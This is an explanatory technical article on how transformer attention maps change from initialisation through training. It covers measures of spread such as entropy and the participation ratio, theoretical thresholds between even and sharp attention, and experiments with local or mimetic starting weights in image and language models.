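# How attention patterns change during training, and the role of initialisation

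## What attention maps are and how their spread is measured

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and small squares of a picture in an image model. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. Tokens in a transformer exchange information through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes weights over the tokens it can draw on, and those weights add up to 1. An attention map is a table of these weights, with one row for each receiving token and one column for each source token. People often interpret the map as showing which parts of the input the model relies on.

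A model starts training with random numbers, called its initialisation, and training adjusts them over many steps. Researchers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and can draw the attention map for the same input at each one. There are three competing descriptions of how maps change. In the first, maps are sharp and localised early on, and later spread out or lose their meaning. In the second, maps begin almost even and sharpen. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, measured untrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model, and found that attention was almost as even as possible. In the third, maps also sharpen, but onto a few particular tokens that may carry little information. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) reports that a randomly initialised model of 468 million parameters shows no such concentration, while two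 widely used trained models, Llama and Mistral, show it clearly. All three descriptions could be right, each for a different kind of model or for different heads within one model. The question is which description holds in which setting, and what a reader can learn from a map at each stage of training. Part of the disagreement may also come from differences in how people measure maps.

### How a head produces a map

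The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j together give an attention score, which is their dot product divided by the square root of dₖ, the length of the key vectors:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

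A function called the softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. In matrix form, the outputs for all tokens are softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V.

Dividing by √dₖ keeps scores from growing with dₖ, the number of components in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With the 64 components they used, unscaled scores would typically differ from zero by about 8. The softmax would then put nearly all the attention weight on one token, and they suspected that the gradients, the signals that drive learning, would become extremely small.

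The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets e ≈ 2.7 times its weight, and a token whose score is 3 higher gets about 20 times the weight. The overall size of the query and key matrices therefore affects how sharp the map is. Doubling both matrices multiplies every score, and so every difference, by four without changing the order of the tokens. The starting weights alone can make a map sharp or blurred before the model has learned anything.

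A transformer runs several heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presents image models in three sizes. The middle one, ViT-Large, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 maps for every picture. Stacking layers also changes what a column of a map refers to. By the tenth layer, the vector at position 3 already contains information from other positions, so weight on it is not simply weight on the third word.

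Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax so that its weight becomes zero. The first token can then attend only to itself, and the hundredth only to itself and the 99 before it. Image models usually have no such mask. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. They add a [CLS] token, which corresponds to no part of the picture and whose final vector summarises the image for classification. Heat maps laid over photographs often show only the [CLS] row of an attention map and leave out the other 196 rows.

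### Measures of spread

The standard measure of how far a row spreads its weight is attention entropy:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

The entropy H is 0 when one token has all the attention weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the weight is spread equally over n tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Dividing H by ln n gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. exp(H) gives the effective number of tokens, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

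*Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) uses the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the squared attention weights, Σⱼ aⱼ². Unlike entropy, it is higher when attention is more concentrated. Its reciprocal is another effective number of tokens, which depends more on the largest weights than the exponential of the entropy does.

If a row has equal weights over 8 tokens, its entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats and the effective number of tokens is 8. If one token instead has weight 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the entropy falls to about 1.33 nats, or about 3.8 effective tokens. The favoured token's score has to be only ln 13 ≈ 2.56 higher than each of the others to produce these weights. Halving or doubling that difference gives the other two mixed rows in the table.

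| Row over 8 tokens | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Entropy / ln 8 | exp(entropy) | Sum of squares | 1 / sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.125 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| Lead of 1.28 | 0.34 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Lead of 2.56 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Lead of 5.13 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| One token only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

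The two effective counts agree at the extremes but differ in between, so a figure of "about four tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing which count was used. Entropy also falls slowly as attention first moves away from uniform. When one token has a third of the weight, nearly three times its equal share, the row still has 93% of maximum entropy, so a row with "near-maximal entropy" can still visibly favour one token.

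Some studies count small weights instead. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, define attention sparsity as the share of weights below a fixed threshold. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, the equal row above has no small weights and the 0.65 row has seven out of eight. At 0.2, the equal row is the sparser of the two because all eight of its weights are below the threshold. Equal weights also shrink as a sequence grows, so part of any rise in this measure with sequence length is due to the length alone.

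All of these describe rows. A column shows how much weight a token receives, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, average it over every position that can attend to the token. For position j in a text of T tokens the average is

(1 / (T − j + 1)) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, with i running from j to T.

An attention map can be concentrated along its rows but even across its columns. If every token attends only to itself, each row is as concentrated as possible, yet all tokens receive the same amount of attention. The causal mask also favours early tokens in the columns. With perfectly even rows over 8 tokens, the first token receives 0.34 on average from the tokens that can attend to it, and the last receives 0.125. *Value Residual Learning* applies the entropy formula to the attention tokens receive, not to rows, and describes higher entropy as stronger clustering, although higher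 entropy in the formula means weaker clustering. Anyone comparing its curves with another study's needs to check both points.

For images there is a further measure, the mean attention distance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it as an analogue of the receptive field in older image networks, the region of the picture that one unit responds to. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, define it as

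(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ δ(i, j)

where N is the number of patches and δ(i, j) is the distance between patches i and j divided by the diagonal of the grid. They remove the [CLS] token first, because it has no location, and rescale the remaining weights in each row to sum to 1. On their 8-by-8 grid a head with even attention scores about 0.42. The most local head in their plainly trained model for the CIFAR-100 image set scored 0.316, not far below that. With a modern training recipe the figure was 0.008, which means that nearly all the weight stayed on the patch itself.

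Distance and entropy are separate properties. A patch that divides its weight equally among four neighbours has the same entropy, ln 4, as one that divides it equally among the four corners of the picture, but its attention distance is shorter. A network can also carry information far across the input even if every head has a short attention distance. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) tested this in video transformers by keeping only the half of the heads with the shortest distances, or only the half with the longest, and then disturbing one part of the input. In early layers, the long-distance half passed more of the disturbance to far-off tokens. In deeper layers, the short-distance half gradually overtook it, because local steps add up across layers.

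### Concentrated, informative, influential

The 0.65 row in the table has an entropy of 1.33 whether the 0.65 falls on a comma or on the noun that a pronoun refers to. Entropy and the other measures of row spread depend only on the weights, not on which tokens receive them. Three questions that people often conflate therefore need separate answers.

The formulas above measure how concentrated a map is from its attention weights alone. Whether the map is informative depends on how it changes from one input to the next, and on whether those changes track what the task needs. Giorlandino and Goldt show that when the starting query and key weights are large enough, an untrained model produces highly concentrated maps whose patterns are random and, in their words, "semantically meaningless". Conversely, a row that splits its weight equally among six relevant tokens out of eight, and follows them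 when they move, is informative even though its entropy is 86% of the maximum.

An attention map alone does not show how much the model's output depends on it, because the values also enter the weighted sum. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, but accounts for only 0.142 of the attention layers' output once they allow for the size and direction of the values. A head can also influence the output even if its map contains no information about the particular text. For example, a head that always attends to the preceding token produces the same map for every text, but later layers may still rely on its output.

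A falling entropy curve over training shows only that attention has become more concentrated. The curve can fall in the same way whether the model has learned to attend to the relevant word or to an attention sink, a token that receives weight regardless of the text's content.

### What goes wrong when comparing checkpoints

Under a causal mask, the maximum entropy rises with position, from 2.08 nats for the 8th token to 6.93 for the 1,024th. A raw average over a long text therefore mostly reflects its later tokens and is not comparable with an average over shorter texts. Luo and colleagues divide each row's entropy by the logarithm of its position, which helps but introduces another bias. A head that always shares its weight equally among four tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.67 at position 8 but 0.20 at position 1,024. *Integral Transformer* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring only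 the last token, which has the most tokens to attend to. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) adds two checks to normalised entropy, one using only the k largest weights and the other only the first 256 positions. For comparing checkpoints, it is safest to use the same texts, cut to the same length, every time.

One column can also dominate the result. In the LLaMA model above, average attention entropy is 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. A fall in entropy during training could therefore mean that every head has become more selective, or that one token now receives most of the weight while the rest is as spread out as before.

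Averaging over heads causes more trouble, partly because the result depends on whether the maps are averaged before or after entropy is computed. If one head puts all its weight on token 1 and another puts all its weight on token 2, each has an entropy of 0, but the average of their maps has an entropy of ln 2. The entropy of an averaged map is never lower than the mean entropy of the separate maps, and averaging the maps first can hide nearly all of a difference between models. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) compared an image model trained in the ordinary way with one trained to give its heads different regions of the picture. Mean normalised entropy per head was 0.884 in the ordinary model and 0.749 in the other. When the heads' maps were averaged first, the figures were 0.927 and 0.917. This comparison is between two finished models, but averaging first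 would also obscure a change between checkpoints of one model. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the heads' maps before it computes entropy.

Computing entropy for each head before averaging avoids that error, but opposite changes can still cancel. If one head goes from 8 effective tokens to 3.8 while another goes from 3.8 to 8, the mean stays the same. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) averages attention entropy over positions and heads, then adds up the layers to get one number for the whole model. A change in that number cannot be traced to particular layers or heads. Luo and colleagues also average over heads, but their finding about untrained GPT-2 models probably holds for nearly all the heads, because a mean close to the maximum leaves little room for sharp ones. After training, a middling average could come from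 many moderately selective heads or from a mixture of very sharp and very even ones.

Averaging maps over inputs raises the same difficulty. If a head attends to a different single token in each of eight texts, its entropy is zero, the minimum, on every text, but its average map is perfectly even and looks the same as that of a head that has learned nothing.

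## What theory says about attention before training

Before training, the query and key matrices contain random numbers, so the attention scores are random too. With starting weights of the usual scale, attention is almost even across tokens. At a much larger scale, it concentrates on a few tokens, but the random weights determine which ones.

### When scores are small

Suppose the T scores in one row are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. This is a reasonable approximation, because each score is a sum of many random products. The average of exp(x) over such a distribution is exp(s²/2), so in a long row the denominator of the softmax is close to

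Z ≈ T exp(s²/2).

The entropy of the row equals ln Z minus the weighted average of the scores. Weighting a Gaussian by exp(x) moves its mean from 0 to s², so the weighted average is about s² and

H ≈ ln T + s²/2 − s² = ln T − s²/2.

For the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the squared weights, the numerator is Σ exp(2xⱼ) ≈ T exp(2s²) and the denominator is Z² ≈ T² exp(s²). Dividing gives

Σⱼ aⱼ² ≈ exp(s²)/T.

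With T = 1,024 and s = 1, entropy is about 6.4 nats out of a possible 6.9, which corresponds to about 620 effective tokens, or about 380 by the participation ratio. The highest of 1,024 such scores is typically around 3.2, which gives its token about 1.5% of the weight. That is 15 times an equal share, but the row as a whole is still close to even.

Vaswani and colleagues' scaling gives attention scores a standard deviation of 1 if the components of queries and keys have variance 1. Starting weights are usually too small to produce that variance. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats untrained attention as uniform because the small starting scale keeps the scores close to zero. The formula fits the nearly maximal entropy that Luo and colleagues measured in untrained GPT-2 models.

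### The threshold between even and sharp attention

These approximations fail when scores are large, because a few terms then dominate the sum Z. Giorlandino and Goldt analyse this case with the Random Energy Model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1980. The model describes a system of N components whose number of possible states grows exponentially with N. Each state has a random Gaussian energy with variance proportional to N, and its probability is proportional to exp(−β × energy), where β is inverse temperature. At high temperature, the probability is spread over a huge number of states. Below a critical temperature, the few states with the lowest energies have most of the probability.

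A row of attention weights has the same mathematical form, with tokens in place of states and scores in place of negative energies. Since a row has T tokens, ln T corresponds to N. The matching standard deviation for the scores is therefore β√(ln T), where β measures how large the initial query and key weights are.

Attention scores differ from the energies in one respect: they are correlated. Let q be the average squared length of a token's vector, divided by its number of components, and let p be the average dot product between two different tokens' vectors, divided by the same number. If the weights give scores a variance of σ² when q = 1, a score has variance σ²q² in general, and two scores in the same row have covariance σ²qp. The covariance comes from a random amount that all scores in the row share. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax, so only the remaining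 variance, σ²q(q − p), affects the map. The critical value is

β_c = √(2 / (q(q − p))).

The 2 comes from counting tokens. In the small-score calculation, most of the weight goes to tokens with scores near s², and a row contains about T exp(−s²/2) of them. This number falls to 1 when s = √(2 ln T), which is also where the formula ln T − s²/2 reaches zero. With larger scores, the row has no tokens near s², and the few highest scores dominate the sum.

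For T = 1,024, q = 1 and p = 0, β_c is √2 ≈ 1.41 and the threshold is a score standard deviation of about 3.7. In the limit of infinitely long sequences, the average participation ratio is

- 0 if β < β_c
- 1 − β_c/β if β > β_c.

Giorlandino and Goldt use β = 1.8 as an example of a sharp start. The ratio is then 0.21, equivalent to about five equally weighted tokens, however long the text is. At twice the critical value, the ratio is 0.5, equivalent to two tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt put β at about 0.02 for their own models with the default settings of Hugging Face, a widely used model library. These models follow the design of BERT, a language model without a causal mask. Ordinary starting weights are thus far below the threshold, so if a language model with such weights has a sharp map early in training, the sharpness has come from training.

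Real sequences are finite, so the transition is gradual. Giorlandino and Goldt expect their infinite-length formulas to be accurate only below β_c/2, because beyond that point the fluctuations of Z are no longer Gaussian. For 1,024 tokens, β_c/2 corresponds to a score standard deviation of 1.86. At that value, the formula exp(s²)/T gives a participation ratio of 1/32, which is already well above zero. The formula also starts to lose accuracy there, because a few high scores dominate Σ exp(2xⱼ).

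They also give a rough estimate of the finite-length correction, T^(−1 + β²/β_c²), which equals exp(s²/2)/T. This is lower than the direct result, exp(s²)/T, because they assume the participation ratio equals the reciprocal of exp(H), and the two differ for uneven rows. With T = 1,024 and s = 1, the rough estimate is 0.0016 and the direct result is 0.0027.

The threshold also affects how the query and key weights begin to train. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated the expected size of these weights' gradients at the first step. Below β_c, the gradients vanish as sequences grow longer, even if the tokens differ, because each output averages over so many tokens that changing one score hardly affects it. In finite sequences, the gradients become very small below about β_c/2, which the researchers confirmed numerically with up to 8,192 tokens.

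The calculation that shows attention stuck on random tokens above the threshold applies only to the first step, so it doesn't rule out starting there. Transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and gradients reach the token embeddings through them whatever the value of β. Once the embeddings change, they lose the regular geometry that the calculation assumes, and the query and key weights can receive a useful signal.

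### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Below the threshold, the danger is rank collapse. If every token attends evenly to all the others, every token receives nearly the same average, and the differences between tokens disappear. Giorlandino and Goldt derive how one attention layer without a skip connection changes the average cosine similarity ρ between tokens (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles). With Y for the participation ratio, the new similarity is

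ρ′ = ρ / ((1 − ρ)Y + ρ).

If tokens start with a similarity of 0.2, their similarity rises to 1 below the threshold, where Y = 0, but only to 0.67 at β = 1.8. Skip connections counteract the collapse by preserving each token's own vector, and the theory gives the minimum strength they need for a network of a given depth. Normalising the vectors before each attention layer instead of after also delays the collapse.

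Above the threshold, the danger is entropy collapse, where tokens remain distinct but each row of the attention matrix puts most of its weight on a few of them. Skip connections do not solve this because they do not change the attention weights. Giorlandino and Goldt's models initialised at β = 1.8 failed to train properly.

The tokens favoured by a sharp attention map at step 0 have no special relevance. They score highly because of the particular random numbers in the query and key matrices, and different random numbers would favour different tokens in the same sentence. The sharpness is evidence only of large starting weights. The model has no understanding of the input at this point, so it loses none if the map later becomes more diffuse.

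*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) describes the side of the threshold where attention is spread evenly. It uses the singular values of the attention matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Every row of the matrix sums to 1, so a vector with all its entries equal passes through unchanged. The paper proves that for input token vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, the largest singular value approaches 1 as the text length T grows, while the second largest shrinks as 2σ/√T, where σ depends only on the scale of the query and key weights. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation 0.5, σ is about 0.53, so the second singular value at T = 1,024 is about 0.03. Because of this spectral gap, the layer preserves what all tokens have in common and suppresses nearly everything else. The result assumes that the weight scale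 stays fixed as T grows, and any fixed scale eventually falls below the threshold √(2 ln T), which rises with T.

Because of the gap, a single attention layer can cause rank collapse if the text is long enough. Nait Saada and colleagues call this rank collapse in width and measure it with the stable rank, which is close to 1 when one direction dominates a matrix. The proof is for idealised inputs, but they also found the gap and the collapse in untrained BERT-family models given real sentences.

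The stable rank can be near 1 even when the tokens are not all identical. With their idealised inputs and Gaussian scores, the outputs for two tokens have an expected dot product of about 1/T and a squared length of about exp(s²)/T, so their cosine similarity is about exp(−s²). This is 0.91 at s = 0.3 and 0.37 at s = 1. Giorlandino and Goldt's value of 1 applies to very long sequences whose tokens already have something in common.

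Nait Saada and colleagues propose subtracting 1/T from every attention weight, which removes the dominant direction and leaves only the departures from an even map. The stable rank then grows in proportion to T. If the map is exactly even, every weight becomes zero and no signal passes through attention. The subtraction only slows the collapse that builds up over many layers. That collapse occurs even if every token attends only to itself, because multiplying by successive random value matrices also makes some directions dominate.

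### When scores depend on similarity

The threshold of 3.7 applies to independent query and key matrices. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, study a model in which the score is β times the cosine similarity between two tokens, so every token is most similar to itself. If a token has similarity ρ with each of the others, its score with itself is higher by β(1 − ρ). For the weight on itself to match the combined weight on all the others, this lead must be about ln n, where n is the number of tokens, which is 6.9 for 1,024 tokens. The critical value is therefore β = ln n/(1 − ρ). Below it, each token averages over all the tokens. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the attention map is a diagonal line and the layer passes its input on unchanged.

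Chen and colleagues also derive the √(ln n) scale for independent Gaussian scores and explain why it differs from the scale in their own model. Among random scores, the gaps between the highest few shrink in proportion to 1/√(ln n) as the row gets longer, while in their model the highest score's lead stays constant. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) obtains another scale, n^(2/(d − 1)), for a fixed query and random tokens in d dimensions. At this scale, about one token is close enough to the query to receive substantial weight, and at larger values attention selects the nearest token. The score size needed for a sharp attention map therefore depends on how the tokens are arranged as well as how many there are. Of the three sets of assumptions, Giorlandino and Goldt's are the closest to ordinary initialisation, where the query and key matrices are unrelated.

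Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, examine the relation between the query and key matrices by multiplying them into a single matrix, which turns any pair of token vectors into a score. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions. If they are all equal and positive, the score is higher for more similar vectors. Bao and colleagues model a text as a random walk, in which each token's vector is the previous one plus random noise. They find that attention localises when the eigenvalues cluster tightly around a mean other than zero, and is uniform when the mean is zero and the spread is finite.

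A positive mean favours tokens in the second half of the text, and a negative mean favours those in the first half. As the sum of the eigenvalues moves further from zero, the favoured stretch narrows towards the middle. Bao and colleagues replace the softmax with straight-line pieces and calculate the probability that a token's weight lies on the sloping piece, where it can contribute to the gradient. They call attention localised if only a few tokens are likely to contribute, which is different from having low entropy. Indeed, they argue that tightly clustered eigenvalues help to prevent both rank collapse and entropy collapse.

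In Bao and colleagues' analysis, attention depends on the eigenvalues of the query-key product as well as the size of the weights. Independent random query and key matrices with mean zero give a product whose eigenvalues sum to zero on average, so ordinary initialisation belongs to the uniform case. Localisation requires the two matrices to become aligned, through training or by design. The analysis covers one layer and depends heavily on the random-walk assumption. When they trained models on Wikipedia text with a penalty that encouraged localisation, the favoured tokens formed scattered bands instead of the single block the theory predicts.

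### Patterns that need no learning

Even when all rows are uniform, a causal mask makes the columns uneven. Row i gives a weight of 1/i to each of the i tokens it can attend to. Averaged over all T rows, position j therefore receives

(1/T) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/T).

For the first of 1,024 positions, the sum in brackets is 7.5. The mean over all positions is 1, because each of the T rows has a total weight of 1 spread over T columns. The first position therefore receives about 7.5 times the mean weight, position 377 receives roughly the mean, and the last position about a thousandth of it. The first token gets more weight only because every later token can attend to it. Its average weight is still small, at 0.007, compared with the 0.708 that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured in a trained LLaMA model.

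Stacking layers strengthens early tokens' advantage, because each position averages over tokens that have already averaged over earlier ones. Without skip connections, the first of 1,024 tokens contributes an equal share (1/1,024) to the last position after one layer, 7.5 times that share after two layers and 29 times after three. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that as layers are added, each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token.

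Skip connections change this result by giving the last token a direct path to its own output. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates that influence on the last position then has a U shape, high at both ends of the text and low in the middle. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 language model, he found that the output at the last position responded about 100 times more strongly to input tokens at the peak than at the trough. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), networks with skip connections need not collapse onto the first token even at infinite depth. The outcome depends on the total amount of mixing that attention does across all layers.

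Chowdhury's measurements do not establish his claim that the advantage of early tokens is the true origin of attention sinks, because they concern influence through the whole network, while the attention map in each untrained layer is nearly even. Li and colleagues link sinks to a different property of the untrained network, the higher variance of the first token's attention output. That output is the token's own value vector, while the output at position 100 is an average of about 100 value vectors and has roughly a hundredth of the variance. The first token's vector is therefore unusual before training starts, and this difference could contribute to the first-token attention that the model learns during training.

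Position encodings, which tell the model where each token is, usually have little effect at step 0. Many recent language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Chowdhury points out that rotating a random Gaussian vector does not change its distribution, so the expected map stays uniform over the allowed tokens. His untrained Qwen2 model had almost the same influence profile with and without RoPE. The untrained GPT-2 models he tested, which add a position vector to each token instead, also had the U shape. His argument applies to the average over random initialisations, so a single head can still have a faint pattern that varies with distance. An encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty for distance from each score would instead make the map local from the start.

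When all the input embeddings are similar, p is larger and the differences between scores shrink. With q = 1, the critical value becomes √(2/(1 − ρ)), which rises from 1.41 for unrelated tokens to 4.5 when their average similarity is 0.9. Untrained layers also create this similarity themselves. Li and colleagues show that a simplified random feed-forward layer with ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, gives two unrelated inputs an expected similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. They also find that tokens within a sequence become more alike with each random attention layer. At the same weight scale, deeper layers therefore tend to have even flatter maps than the first.

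When only some tokens resemble each other, their scores are correlated, and the map contains visible patterns. Giorlandino and Goldt's formula for the correlation implies that any given query tends to give similar weights to tokens with similar vectors. Without position encodings, it gives two occurrences of the same word exactly the same weight. In a photograph, neighbouring patches of sky have similar vectors, so a random head tends to give the whole sky a similar weight, and its map can follow the sky's outline. These patterns depend on the input but not on anything the model has learned about the task. They can also be very faint. With a score standard deviation of 0.05, weights typically differ from an equal share by only about 5%, but a heat map whose colours run from the smallest weight to the largest shows these differences at full contrast.

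## Experiments that change the starting weights

Researchers can test the effect of initialisation by training the same model several times on the same data and changing only its starting weights. Several of the experiments below also change the architecture or depth, which makes it harder to tell what effect the starting weights had.

### Small and large random weights

Giorlandino and Goldt trained transformers with one layer and one head on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. They masked 15% of the tokens, and the models had to predict them. Between runs, they varied only β, the scale of the initial query and key weights, from small values to values above the critical 1.41. Each model trained for one pass over the data.

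When β was small, attention diversified over time and the models learned the task. When β was large, attention entropy quickly fell to nearly zero and the models failed to learn effectively. The sharp maps did not later spread out, so these runs are evidence against "sharp early, diffuse late", at least for this kind of sharpness. Giorlandino and Goldt believe escaping such a start would take prohibitively long. The models trained for a single pass through the data, so the runs can't show whether they would eventually escape.

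Giorlandino and Goldt also trained deep BERT-style models on the same stories. Models with 60 layers and β ≈ 0.02 trained well when the skip connections had a strength of 1.5 or 2, but failed because of rank collapse at a strength of 1. The skip strength is a fixed part of the architecture, so the starting weights do not explain that difference. The models that started at β = 1.8 failed at all three skip strengths. They had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause, but the comparison includes no 12-layer model with a small β. The one-layer runs are therefore clearer evidence about initialisation.

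Nait Saada and colleagues proposed subtracting 1/T from every attention weight. In another group's preliminary runs with 30 layers, models with this correction trained in regimes where ordinary attention failed.

### Image models that start local

Random weights are not the only possible start. Convolutional networks, an older type of image model, compute each output from a small neighbourhood of the picture, and this helps them learn from few images. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, built a transformer whose heads start out in a similar way. Each head combines two maps:

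aᵢⱼ = (1 − g) · softmax(content scores) + g · softmax(position scores)

The content scores are the usual products of queries and keys. The position score is −α‖δᵢⱼ − Δ‖² plus a constant that cancels in the softmax, where δᵢⱼ is the offset from patch i to patch j. The head therefore attends most to the patch at offset Δ, and a larger α narrows its focus. With nine heads, the nine offsets can cover a 3-by-3 block, like a convolutional filter. Each head has a learned gate g between 0 and 1. The gate starts at about 0.73, so position initially determines most of the attention map, but training can lower g.

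d'Ascoli and colleagues used these heads in the first 10 of 12 layers and trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The average gate fell in every one of the 10 layers. It reached about 0 in layers 6 to 10, which means that those layers ended up practically ignoring the position scores. In layers 1 to 5, some heads kept a high gate. The mean attention distance grew in all 10 layers, most strongly in the first and the last few, while the second layer stayed especially local.

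The final attention maps of a smaller version with four heads per layer show the same mixture. In layer 2, two heads attended according to the content of the picture, one attended to a broad area set by position, and one was still tightly focused. By layer 10, the heads attended according to content.

The comparison model, DeiT, is a vision transformer with ordinary attention and a carefully tuned training recipe. Its attention maps changed in the opposite direction. Averaged over 100 images, they looked random before training. After training, most first-layer heads attended to the query patch and its immediate surroundings, while tenth-layer heads attended over long distances. Attention distance fell in all layers during the first few epochs, then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose in the upper ones. At the end of training, DeiT's attention was still less local than ConViT's.

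The two models learned the same task from the same photographs, but attention in one began local and spread out, while attention in the other began diffuse and became more local. The direction of change therefore depends on the starting weights and doesn't by itself show whether a model is gaining or losing useful attention patterns.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also show an ordinary untrained map for a single photograph, in which the shapes in the picture are easy to recognise, as theory predicts when similar patches have similar vectors.

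ConViT was more accurate than DeiT, but only part of the improvement came from initialisation. The results below are for nine-head models trained on either all or 10% of ImageNet.

| Attention in the first 10 layers | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DeiT) | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Gated, without the local start | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Gated, with the local start | 82.2% | 59.7% |
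| Gated and frozen, without the local start | 73.7% | 44.8% |
| Gated and frozen, with the local start | 78.6% | 54.3% |

The second and third rows differ only in their starting weights, which changed the result by 0.8 percentage points with all the data and 2.8 with a tenth of it. Most of ConViT's advantage comes from the new architecture. Initialisation mattered more when attention was frozen, as the last two rows show. With frozen local attention, the model came within half a point of DeiT on the full data.

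### Patterns written into the query and key weights

It is also possible to start with structured maps without changing the architecture. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, noticed that in pretrained image transformers the product of the query and key matrices often resembles the identity matrix plus noise. They imitated this in new models by choosing weights for which

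W_Q W_Kᵀ ≈ 0.7 Z + 0.7 I,

where Z is a random matrix and I is the identity. With the identity alone, similar vectors score higher, so a token usually scores highest with itself. The vectors also contain position encodings that are similar for nearby patches. The resulting map has a strong diagonal and some additional weight on neighbours. Trockman and Kolter also set the product of the value and output matrices close to a negative multiple of the identity.

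On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this method raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 86.07% to 90.78% after 100 epochs. A further experiment added the parts of the method one at a time. With only the sinusoidal position encodings that the method requires, accuracy was 87.39%. Adding the query-key start, which shapes the initial attention maps, raised it by about 1.8 points to 89.17%, and then adding the value-output start raised it to 91.38%.

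On ImageNet, the full method improved accuracy from 67.80% to 71.92% with a 150-epoch recipe, but only from 72.08% to 72.65% with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. Good initialisation can evidently help less when the rest of the training procedure is better suited to transformers. For language, where pretrained GPT-2 has a different weight pattern, the same method reduced perplexity from 28.87 to 28.21 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

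After training on CIFAR-10, the model with the mimetic start had attention maps in its early layers similar to those of an ImageNet-pretrained model, which also have a strong diagonal. The maps in its later layers were more like those of a model trained on CIFAR-10 from an ordinary start. In ordinary ImageNet training, the last layers develop a broadcasting pattern that spreads information across the image. This pattern was less clear in the ImageNet model with the mimetic start, so initialisation also affected patterns that it had not directly created.

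*Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) imitates convolution more closely. Ordinary convolutional filters contain negative numbers, which a softmax can't produce. The method therefore uses impulse filters, in which each head attends to a single patch at a fixed offset. Because no image is available before training, the method sets the query and key weights to produce these attention maps from position encodings alone.

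*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with another way of storing the same pattern, a learnable matrix of numbers called a mask, which is applied directly to the attention scores. Each entry m adds ln σ(m) to a score, where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This term is close to 0 when m is large and positive, and strongly negative when m is large and negative, so the mask can leave attention between some pairs of patches almost unchanged and nearly block it between others. The table lists the best accuracy reached during training, averaged over three runs. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

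| Start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default random weights | 93.93% | 77.26% | 83.47% |
| Mimetic query and key weights | 94.98% | 79.01% | 84.55% |
| Impulse filters in query and key weights | 95.03% | 79.62% | 83.51% |
| Impulse filters in a mask that cannot change | 94.60% | 79.84% | 83.87% |
| Impulse filters in a learnable mask | 95.95% | 82.06% | 85.83% |

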